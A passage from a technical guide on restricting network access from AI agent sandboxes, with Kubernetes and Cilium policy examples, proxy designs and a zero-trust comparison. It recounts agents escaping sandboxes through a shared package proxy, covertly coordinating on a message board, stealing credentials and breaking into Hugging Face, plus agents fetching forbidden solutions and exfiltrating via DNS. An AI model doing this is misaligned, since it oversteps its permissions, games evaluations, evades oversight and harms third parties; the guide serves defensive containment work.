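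A permitted name can also lead to an internal address, because whoever controls a domain's DNS records can point them anywhere. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explains that name rules behave like address rules, which by default do not match pods or machines in the cluster. An agent therefore can't reach a pod through a permitted name that points to it, but it could reach a database elsewhere on the company's network, or the metadata address, this way on the permitted port.

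Cilium's term "world" is similarly easy to misread. It covers everything outside the cluster, so a rule that permits "world" to give an agent internet access also lets the agent reach the company's private machines outside the cluster. Unlike Kubernetes' own policies, Cilium's can include explicit deny rules, which override any allow rule. An operator who needs a broad allow rule can add deny rules for the private address ranges and the metadata address.

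Cilium also recommends intercepting lookups only to the cluster's own DNS server. If the sandbox can use other servers, a less trustworthy one could return any address for a permitted name, and Cilium would allow connections to that address.

Vercel's sandbox product filters encrypted connections by the site name that a program sends before encryption begins. Vercel checks this name against the policy and, if the policy doesn't allow the site, rejects the connection before any data passes. This distinguishes sites that share an address without decrypting anything. But the program in the sandbox could send a false name, so a filter also has to check that the connection goes to the named site. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access unless the customer sets a policy.

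### Forward proxies

A forward proxy looks up domain names itself, so the sandbox needs no DNS access. V7 removes DNS from its sandboxes and writes the proxy's address into a local file so that programs can find the proxy.

V7's proxy refuses a request if the name resolves to any address that is not public. This includes private, loopback and link-local addresses, and the link-local range contains the metadata address. Otherwise, the proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so a later DNS change cannot redirect the connection to an internal machine.

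This check must also apply to permitted names. An earlier version of Docker's agent sandbox blocked internal addresses by default, but it skipped the check "for performance" on hosts that the user had expressly allowed. It would therefore have let an agent connect to an internal machine if a permitted name pointed there.

A check that rejects every private address also blocks internal services the agent is meant to use, such as "sales-db.internal". The safest exception covers one address and one port. If the operator turned the check off instead, any permitted name could resolve to an internal address and let the agent connect to it.

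Forward proxies differ in how they match names. In Docker's current sandbox, a rule for `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not example.com itself. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives access to everything on it, including content that strangers have uploaded. The sandbox blocks UDP and ICMP whatever the user allows.

### Proxies that decrypt traffic

An ordinary forward proxy relays encrypted data without reading it, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload. To check individual requests, the proxy has to decrypt them. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy. For each site, the proxy then creates a certificate in that site's name, reads the request, and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site.

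METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a proxy of this kind in Hawk, a system for running evaluations of AI agents. By default, the proxy passes only requests that normally read data to a permitted host. For GitHub and two similar sites, it also passes the requests that git needs to copy a repository, so an agent can download code but not upload it. Operators can permit other request methods on particular paths. METR points out that these rules restrict the request method but not the data a script might put into an address or header.

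Path rules, including those in mesh policies, work only if the proxy and the site parse a path the same way. Hawk's proxy converts different spellings of a path to a single form before it checks and forwards the request. It also removes headers that some sites use in place of the request's actual method or path. Otherwise, a script could send a harmless-looking request with a header that turned it into a deletion.

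Decrypting traffic breaks some software. Programs that accept only one certificate reject the proxy's substitute, and sites that ask for a client certificate also fail. Hawk's proxy does not support WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC, and Java programs typically ignore the settings that point to it. V7 sets five variables so that programs written in different languages trust its certificate. simedw warns that if the operator misses one, the agent may turn off certificate checks, and that it can also do this in the code it writes.

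### A policy for the eight services

In the example with eight services, the agent could use seven, although its task needs only the reporting database and the package proxy. Suppose the sandbox is a pod labelled "report-agent" on a cluster that uses Cilium. The database is at 10.20.4.7, on a machine outside the cluster, and the package proxy is another pod. The operator could write these policies:

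```yaml
# 1. Pods in this namespace start with no connections, in or out.
#    This also covers a sandbox that someone forgot to label.
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}                    # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
# 2. The report agent may contact two services.
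apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: report-agent-egress
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: report-agent}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.4.7/32}  # the database machine only
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}    # and only the database port
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages}
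      podSelector:                   # no hyphen: both must match
        matchLabels: {app: package-proxy}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
---
# 3. The agent may look up those two names and no others.
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: report-agent-dns
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: report-agent}
  egress:
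  - toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
      rules:
        dns:                         # every other name is refused
        - matchName: sales-db.internal
        - matchName: package-proxy.packages.svc.cluster.local
    toEndpoints:                     # only the cluster's own DNS server
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
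```

With the egress rules in place, the earlier calculation finds two usable services instead of seven. The first pass adds the database, which accepts the agent's token, and the package proxy, which accepts anyone. The cache, the dashboard and the message queue's admin interface would still accept the agent's requests, but no rule permits the connections. The second pass adds nothing, because the agent cannot contact the metadata service to get the file store's credential, and no rule permits a connection to the file store anyway.

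Even if the agent found the customer database's password in one of the two remaining services, it could still reach only those two, because the sandbox cannot connect to the database. The agent could reach more if one of the two services sent requests elsewhere on its behalf. It could also reach more if any of the eight services ran directly on the sandbox's machine, because Kubernetes' policies always allow traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on.

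The policies contain no rule for the private ranges or the metadata address, because default deny already blocks them. They also contain no rule for IPv6. The only address range they permit is a single IPv4 address, so connections to outside IPv6 addresses match no rule and fail.

Default deny blocks DNS lookups, which makes programs fail, so operators often add a general policy that permits all traffic to the DNS server. Here, such a policy would cancel the DNS rule's list of names. According to Cilium, a rule's conditions on a port have no effect if another rule opens the same port without conditions.

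A lookup of a permitted name may also fail. Pods often try the name with the cluster's own suffixes first, and Cilium refuses those longer names because they are not on the list. Some common container images then stop without trying the name as written. The operator can set the pod to try the plain name first, or have Cilium answer that the longer names do not exist. On a cluster without Cilium, the operator can leave out the third policy and write both addresses into the pod's local hosts file.

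### Keeping the policy out of the agent's hands

These rules restrict the agent only if it cannot change them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes training a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents on programming and other tasks. The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox and could alter almost any file, including system tools. The researchers therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox and enforced the network rules outside it, in a proxy and a Kubernetes network policy.

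On Kubernetes, an agent might change its own restrictions by relabelling its pod. A service mesh identifies a pod by its service account, but Cilium uses the pod's labels, so anyone who can change those labels can choose which policy applies. In Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, a sandbox labelled "team-a" can copy a repository from GitHub, while one labelled "team-b" cannot until the operator adds a second policy for that label. The pods also have separate service accounts, but deleting those accounts would not change the result.

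An agent should not be able to create or edit pods in the sandbox namespace. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents cannot connect to the Kubernetes API. They send each request to a gateway, which checks it and passes it to a separate tool that holds the necessary credentials.

A pod could also escape the policy by using its host machine's network. Kubernetes provides a rule for its Agent Sandbox project that rejects any sandbox configured to do this. The rule applies when someone tries to create the sandbox, before any of the agent's code runs.

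People can weaken a policy too, for example by copying a task file that requests internet access. Hawk has two levels of isolation. At the "standard" level, the task's files determine what the sandbox can contact. At the "strict" level, the person who sets up the evaluation decides, and Hawk rejects a task that requests internet access if that person has not permitted any hosts. In Docker's product, an organisation's central rules similarly override the rules that users set on their own machines.

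### Five designs compared

Hawk, Docker's sandboxes and Podala Narasimha's architecture serve evaluation or everyday use, while Zarov and colleagues built their design for training. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, another evaluation design, which tests coding agents and keeps them away from the expected answers.

| Design | What the sandbox can contact by default | Most detailed rule | Where enforcement happens |
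|---|---|---|---|
| Podala Narasimha's architecture | Usually nothing outside the cluster | Host name and port | Network plugin |
| Hawk | The cluster's DNS server and the task's other containers | Method and path | Network plugin and, at the strict level, a proxy |
| Docker Sandboxes | Depends on which of three presets the user chooses | Host name, or address and port | Proxy on the host |
| Avalon-M1 | Only what the current phase permits | Method and path | Proxy and Kubernetes network policy |
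| SplitBench | A relay to the model provider | Host name | Relay, proxy and the host's firewall |

Podala Narasimha separates the agent program, which needs the model, from the sandboxes that run its code, which usually need no outside connection. If a task requires the internet, a person has to approve the access, and the sandbox connects through a proxy that inspects its traffic. How easily an operator can permit hosts by name depends on the cloud provider. Azure requires a paid add-on, and Google limits a policy to 50 addresses. The standard network plugin on AWS cannot do it, so operators need Cilium or a proxy.

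Hawk reads the same Compose files as Docker but interprets them more strictly. If a file does not mention networks, Docker normally gives its containers internet access, while Hawk gives them none.

| What the Compose file says | Internet access | Other services in the same task |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | No | None |
| A network marked `internal: true` | No | Only those on the same network |
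| Nothing | No, unless another service opens it | All, if the file defines no networks |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Yes | All, if the file defines no networks |
| One ordinary bridge network that every service joins | Yes | All |

Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox rather than to a single service. If one service uses `bridge`, all the others get internet access too, except any set to `none`. If a file gives one service internet access but puts another only on an internal network to keep it offline, Hawk rejects the file rather than silently putting the second service online.

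Hawk's standard setup on AWS also blocks every sandbox in the cluster from reaching the main private subnet, the metadata address and a second address that pods get credentials from, whatever a task requests. Cilium's deny rules override its allow rules, so a task with full internet access still cannot contact databases in that subnet.

Some of Hawk's strictest sandboxes are virtual machines without a network card, and their traffic goes through a proxy. When a program looks up a domain name, it receives a stand-in address, and the proxy looks up the real one. Ordinary programs can therefore still use names without sending lookups to an outside DNS server. IPv6 is unavailable in these sandboxes, and UDP to outside destinations fails.

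The designs also resolve conflicting rules differently. Kubernetes' own policies allow a connection if any one of them permits it. In Docker's product, a rule that denies a connection always overrides one that allows it. Zarov and colleagues put their rules in order, and Hawk's proxy applies the first request rule that matches. An operator who moves rules from one system to another could therefore open connections by accident.

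Avalon-M1 needed this kind of order because agents kept finding new ways to get answers. In one set of programming tasks, the researchers removed later versions of the code, which contained the solution, from the sandbox. In 24 of the next 66 sessions they audited, agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Agents could also get answers from public package registries. For tasks in Go, the official registry would supply later versions of the task's own code, so the researchers denied that project and its copies before permitting the rest of the registry.

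The rules also had to change during a task, because setup has to download code and packages that the agent should not be able to fetch later. Each sandbox starts under one policy and switches to another before the agent's first command. Setup does not continue until the new policy is in force. The switch also closes every connection made under the old policy, because a download tool left running from setup could otherwise keep using its connection. On Google's clusters, by contrast, existing connections stay open even after an operator deletes the name-based policy that permitted them.

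When Avalon-M1's proxy refuses a request, it sends an error that gives the reason. A packet filter that silently drops packets can leave a program waiting until it times out, and the agent may not realise that a policy blocked the request. The proxy can also record what a new policy would block without blocking anything, which helps an operator find missing permissions before enforcing the policy.

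SplitBench gives the agent at most two routes out of the sandbox. A relay carries requests to the model provider, and a proxy carries web traffic if the task permits any sites. The proxy blocks a permitted domain name if it resolves to an internal address, and it blocks an encrypted connection that names a different site from the one requested. The relay normally forwards only text-generation requests, because a provider may also offer file storage or web search. A web search runs on the provider's machines, so its traffic would bypass the proxy.

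Houlamy and colleagues also plan for an agent taking over the relay or the proxy. Firewall rules on the host stop both from contacting the host or any private address. In most designs, an agent that compromised the proxy could reach any internal service the proxy can reach.

SplitBench withstood a campaign in which an AI model made 360 attempts to pass tasks without solving them. This is little evidence about its network controls, because the model's instructions ruled out attacks on the relay, the proxy and the host. The researchers reviewed the code for those parts separately.

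## What can an agent still reach through a permitted service?

The policies allow the report agent to reach two services, the reporting database and the package proxy. Each service has its own connections, which the sandbox's egress policy does not cover. If the agent can make the package proxy send a request, that request leaves from the proxy's location in the network. An agent's transitive reach is the set of further services it can reach this way.

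### Connections, stored data and authority

A package proxy has internet access that the sandboxes lack, because it has to download packages from public registries. It also stores packages that other teams install, and it may hold a password for a commercial registry. A flaw in the proxy could let an agent use any of these for purposes the proxy's makers did not intend.

Stored data can extend an agent's reach even if the proxy never sends a request for the agent. An agent that can write to a shared store could change what other programs install from it, and one that can only read might find passwords left there. Two sandboxes with no network path between them can also exchange messages through a store that both can write to.

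An egress rule also does not limit what the agent can do at a permitted service. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a gym's agent whose authority limited which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants authority to shrink each time one party passes a task to another. A package proxy that uses its own broad rights for any caller instead expands the caller's authority, as Tymshare's compiler did.

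### The eight services, counted a third time

Suppose the default-deny policies are in force, but the agent can make the package proxy send requests for it. The proxy is on the flat network, and its machine has the same cloud role as the sandbox's machine. We can then calculate the agent's effective access as follows.

1. The first pass adds the reporting database and the package proxy, as before. Because the proxy now sends requests for the agent, its position joins the positions the agent can use.
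2. From that position, the agent can use the cache, the dashboard and the message queue's admin interface. It can also use the metadata service on the proxy's machine, which returns a credential for the role.
3. The file store accepts that credential.
4. The fourth pass adds nothing.

The agent can use seven services again, although every connection from the sandbox still goes to a permitted address and port. The last column of the table shows what happens if the proxy is allowed to contact only outside registries.

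| Service | No egress policy | Default deny | Default deny, proxy on the flat network | Default deny, proxy limited to registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cache | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dashboard | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Message queue's admin interface | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Customer database | No | No | No | No |
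| Metadata service | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| File store | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usable internal services | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

On the example's Cilium cluster, the operator could limit the proxy with one more policy:

```yaml
# The package proxy may contact two outside sites and nothing else.
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: package-proxy-egress
  namespace: packages
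spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: package-proxy}
  egress:
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: pypi.org
    - matchName: files.pythonhosted.org
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
  - toEndpoints:                     # the cluster's own DNS server
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
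      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: pypi.org
        - matchName: files.pythonhosted.org
```

The network plugin enforces this limit from outside the proxy, so the limit would still hold if an agent gained administrator rights over the proxy. Many proxies have their own list of permitted sites, but an agent with those rights could edit that list. The limit would not hold if the agent got from the proxy's container to the machine underneath, because the machine has its own network access. A separate firewall around the machine would restrict that access.

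It is therefore worth working out what the agent can reach twice, first assuming that every service works as designed and then assuming that the agent controls every service it can contact. Under the second assumption, the reporting database is as much of a problem as the proxy, because it is also on the flat network and an agent that took it over could send requests from there. A database server seldom needs to start connections, so the operator can usually block most of its outbound traffic without breaking anything.

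### OpenAI's package proxy

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped through a package proxy in much this way and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a research environment that gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could browse through a shared, centrally controlled web cache.

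The containers got software packages from an internal server running JFrog Artifactory instead of from public registries. Many tasks used the same credential for this server. The containers had no direct route to the internet, as in the default-deny example, but they could still reach the server, which had its own outside connections.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the proxy, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note on the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the proxy as a message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential OpenAI had issued for getting packages also let them leave files for one another.

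On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the proxy. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. In June, an agent got the proxy to contact a service on the proxy's own loopback interface. On 26 June, agents started with the shared credential and used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation that was using the proxy as a message board and as a way into the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

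The agents' traffic brought the proxy down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable functions and built a replacement, which came online early on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy.

### From the proxy to Hugging Face

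On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent had already broken out of its sandbox. The agent got around the controls by going through the proxy, which they permitted.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production servers between 11 and 13 July. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

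Inside Hugging Face, the agents used their network access to get credentials, then used those credentials to gain more access. They obtained temporary cloud credentials through the metadata service on servers that process users' datasets. One server's account gave them access to a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. A key to the company's virtual private network (VPN) then let them connect an outside machine to the internal network. That machine ran an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. From the internal network, the agents got past the network restrictions around the source code. They went from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

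In one case, narrow permissions did limit what an agent could reach. The agent took a server's temporary credentials and could use them to read information about that server, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of the proxy's cloud roles led OpenAI to its own agents. The alert came from separate activity that had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. That day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud. They also used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from the proxy's container to the machine underneath, and took administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster. Agents running a different model had regained administrator rights over the proxy that day, using key material that earlier agents had left in a part of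 its storage that anyone could read. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

OpenAI is describing its own failure here, but others have examined parts of the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also concluded that agents had coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it.

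The incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would behave like this, because the test was about hacking and the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software from those products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, the attempts in May started with a spreadsheet and a missing file, so the models did not need a hacking task to start probing the proxy.

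### Why the agents looked for a way out

No model has produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts, and its creators say some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says they were a significant factor in why models probed their sandboxes. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

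The two findings are hard to separate. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps working, which gives it more time to come across the board, so the 93% may partly reflect time spent rather than a deliberate decision to cheat. Either way, an agent with a missing file or an unsolvable task is more likely to look for a way around the problem through the services the sandbox permits. Operators can make this less likely by checking that each task is possible with the access they have granted, and by letting the agent report that it is stuck.

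Training probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which a model got a positive reward after using off-limits parts of its environment. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

### Two network layers that do not depend on each other

OpenAI first responded by denying all outbound connections from these workloads and removing Artifactory from the environment. Its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, then announced longer-term changes, citing both the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

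The technical report draws a general lesson about networks. Blocking direct internet access is not enough if a workload can exploit shared services, private links or cloud systems that provide "transitive paths" out. The new design has several parts:

- High-risk code runs in a virtual machine.
- Two sets of network controls apply to that code, one at the sandbox and another at the level of the whole cluster. An agent that defeats the first still faces the second.
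- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached internet service that specific tasks need.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still contact.
- Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the aim is that no single compromised workload can open a path to the internet or to internal networks. In the eight-service example, the two layers would be the policy on the package proxy's pod and a firewall around its machine. They are independent only if no single account or flaw can defeat both. If both took their settings from the same cluster, an agent that gained administrator rights there could change both.

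The cached internet service is now where the package proxy once was, and it has to withstand the same kind of probing. OpenAI says it applies the same security controls to that service. Name lookup (DNS) is another service that is easy to forget. In late September, about five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to contact an outside chatbot.

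### GitLab's rule for allowlists

Operators usually judge each destination on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that this misses half the risk, because an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over". The same applies to automated build systems and any other setup that runs code behind an allowlist.

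GitLab published four recommendations on 12 August, before OpenAI's full account appeared, so readers can check each one against what happened.

1. *Block the functions that a build client never uses.* A client that only downloads packages does not need the proxy's admin or configuration functions. OpenAI did something similar on 5 and 6 July, when it blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Agents were out again within two days through a different flaw. The measure reduces the number of flaws within an agent's reach, but it cannot cover a flaw in the download functions themselves.
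2. *Restrict what the proxy can contact.* GitLab recommends limiting it to the registries it serves. This would have closed the general route to the internet whichever flaw the agents found, provided that the limit was outside the proxy. By 5 July, agents had already changed the proxy's own configuration.
3. *Monitor the proxy.* Normal package traffic consists of short connections and small downloads, so long connections, large uploads, repeated requests for packages that do not exist and any call to an admin function stand out. OpenAI did receive a relevant alert on 27 June, but staff let the evaluation continue. Monitoring would have helped only if the alert had led someone to stop the run.
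4. *Treat any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the internet.* The operator would then patch it quickly, require a login and give it few privileges. A shared credential for many sandboxes would be hard to justify under this rule.

The second measure would probably have helped most, because it does not require anyone to know about a flaw in advance or notice an attack. It would not have prevented the message board, which needed only a shared place to write. OpenAI could have prevented that by giving sandboxes read-only access to the packages, or by giving each run its own copy.

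### Permitted public services can carry data out

Limiting the proxy to outside registries keeps the number of internal services the agent can reach at two, but the agent may still be able to send data to the registries. Public registries accept packages from anyone with an account, and an agent might find or create one. In an incident Anthropic reported, a Claude model opened an account on Python's public registry and uploaded a malicious package.

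Agents at OpenAI repeatedly used public services in this way. On 26 May, some agents that had permission to browse through the web cache used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face and set up their own relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. In July, agents kept tools and stolen credentials in someone else's account on a public storage service. They also copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets on its own site.

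A model provider's address carries the same risk, although an agent often cannot work without it. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about sandboxing, notes that Anthropic once overlooked that data could leave through the file service at its own API address. A rule that allows the address doesn't check which account a key belongs to, so a script with someone else's key could upload files to that person's account.

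A decrypting proxy can block many such uploads. For packages, a stricter option is to fill the store in advance and give it no outside connection while agents are running. Agents then cannot install any package missing from the store.

### Can a sandbox contain a capable agent?

The incident divided security specialists and AI safety researchers. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out mainly to assess arguments that others had made.

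Many security specialists blame poor engineering. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with suitable software around it. He thinks people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Much of the record supports the criticism of OpenAI's engineering. Many sandboxes shared one credential, and staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not stop the activity. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the proxy in early July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

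Others doubt that better conventional engineering would be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough that the firm concluded an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills, because it exposes too much software to attack. At OpenAI, too, several of the flaws were previously unknown, so installing patches promptly would not have removed them.

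How likely a model is to leave its sandbox also matters. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple measures cut this by up to 96%. These rates do not show how often agents would leave a well-built sandbox, because the tests used weak sandboxes and were designed to tempt the models to leave.

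Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they do not think containing agents is a solved problem. They expect the methods to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in them. They would put additional money into control rather than alignment (training models to pursue the goals their operators intend).

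The network evidence fits their view fairly well. Trail of Bits tested the barrier around the code, and a stronger barrier would not have closed the route through OpenAI's proxy. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine gains much less if a separate control still blocks its connections, as OpenAI's did on 9 July. How well a sandbox contains an agent therefore depends heavily on which services it permits and what those services can connect to. If a coding agent needs only one database and a fixed set of packages, an operator can keep the list of permitted services very short.

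For other agents, the list of permitted services cannot be short. In a passage Willison reproduces, Green points out that OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package store. Green argues that if personal assistants replaced the training runs, and email, chat and shared documents replaced the package store, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. An operator can take a package store away from a coding agent, but a personal assistant is of little use if it cannot read or send messages.

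## Would authentication on every service make network restriction unnecessary?

In the running example, the agent could use three of the eight services (the cache, the dashboard and the message queue's admin interface) because they required no login. An operator could add logins to those three and leave the network unchanged. An influential school of network security gives good reasons to start with the logins.

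### Checking who calls instead of where from

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the principles of this school, which is called zero trust. An organisation should assume that an attacker is already on its network. It should not trust a request more because of where it comes from, and should check the caller's identity and device each time. The older approach puts a strong firewall around the network but few checks inside it, so little stops attackers who get past the firewall from moving between machines.

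Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, described how Google set out to replace its privileged internal network on these lines. Suppose an engineer opens an internal tool for reviewing code:

1. The tool's public address leads to an access proxy that faces the internet. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a machine Google manages.
2. The proxy sends the engineer to a login page, which asks for a second factor as well as the usual login and then issues a token.
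3. The proxy checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that Google currently trusts both enough for this tool.
4. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request. It repeats the checks for each later request.

The procedure is the same in a Google office and in a coffee shop.

Authentication at each service has an advantage over an egress policy because it applies to every caller, whatever route the request took. When OpenAI's agents made a package proxy send requests for them, the rules around their sandboxes did not cover those requests, but a login at the receiving service would have covered them. Rose and colleagues compare the problem to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint mixes freely and is treated as screened. They want the area behind each checkpoint to be as small as possible, which means moving the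 check close to the service.

Network rules also do not limit what a caller does at a service it is allowed to reach. Dividing the network into smaller segments does not stop an agent from misusing a broad credential there.

### Google and NIST kept network limits as well

In practice, zero trust can be combined with network restriction. Ward and Beyer report that Google put employees' computers in its buildings on an "unprivileged network" that led only to the internet, configuration systems and a few basic services such as name lookup. A strictly managed access list separated it from the rest of Google's network. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) explained in a follow-up article, *BeyondCorp*, that Google also kept separate networks for laboratories and testing, and could move a suspect device to a quarantine network.

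Rose and colleagues likewise say that a full zero-trust design combines identity rules with network segmentation. They warn that if an organisation relies on identity over an open network, an intruder can still map the network and flood services with traffic. They recommend making most services reachable only through a point that enforces the policy. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), also calls microsegmentation, which isolates small groups of resources from one another, "a critical component" of zero trust. NIST recommends both network-tier and identity-tier policies for cloud applications, according to Help Net Security's *Access control in cloud-native applications in multi-location environments (NIST SP 800-207)*.

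Google also found it hard to put a login on every service. When its engineers analysed traffic on the corporate network, they found services still running that Google had supposedly shut down, so nobody would have thought to add a login to them. Some older programs used their own protocols and did not fit behind the access proxy, and some simple devices could not feasibly hold certificates. Google allowed exceptions for services that were hard to move, each with a named owner and an expiry date. A default-deny egress policy blocks an agent from reaching forgotten services without anyone having to find them.

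Agents raise another problem because BeyondCorp identifies the device and the person but not the program making the request. A coding agent on an engineer's approved laptop would probably pass both checks if it could use the laptop's certificate and the engineer's login session. In 2020, Rose and colleagues described part of this problem for software agents that manage security systems. They noted that such an agent might need only an API key where a person needs a second factor, and that an attacker might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf.

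### Treating the agent as part of the network

Tran and colleagues appeal to a principle, set out in 1984 by Saltzer and two other computer scientists, that a function belongs at the endpoints of a network when only the endpoints can perform it completely. The endpoint here is the agent, and they do not trust it to police itself, so they place the control in the network.

The design gives every agent a sidecar, whose rules come from a central control program that the agent cannot reach. The sidecar examines each message, tool call and outside request, and can allow it, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask the user. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. A second component decides the rest based on the task, the data and the recipient. For example, it might let medical details go to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service. This is meant to address the objection that network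 rules cannot account for how a caller uses a permitted connection.

Tran and colleagues admit that an attacker could feed this component misleading context to win approval for a harmful request. Their design also cannot control data after it leaves the organisation. Fixed rules suit a known set of agents, but real agents start helpers and pick up new tools as they work. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. The design also depends on all of the agent's traffic passing through the sidecar, and guaranteeing that would take a separate network policy, as it does with a service mesh.

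The two camps' positions overlap. Tran and colleagues include ordinary role-based permissions among their fixed rules and expect to connect their design to an organisation's existing identity system.

### The eight services, counted a fourth time

Suppose the operator adds logins to the cache, the dashboard and the queue's admin interface, gives the agent none of the passwords, and leaves the network flat. The agent can still use the reporting database, the package proxy and the metadata service, which supplies a credential for the file store. It can therefore use four services, compared with seven without the logins and two under the egress policy.

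| Network | Usable services, no added logins | Usable services, with the three logins |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no egress policy | 7 | 4 |
| Default deny | 2 | 2 |
| Default deny, but the package proxy sends requests for the agent | 7 | 4 |

Requiring authentication on every service would not keep the agent out of the file store, which already checks every caller, because the agent has a genuine credential. The metadata service supplies credentials to programs that have none, so requiring a login there would defeat its purpose.

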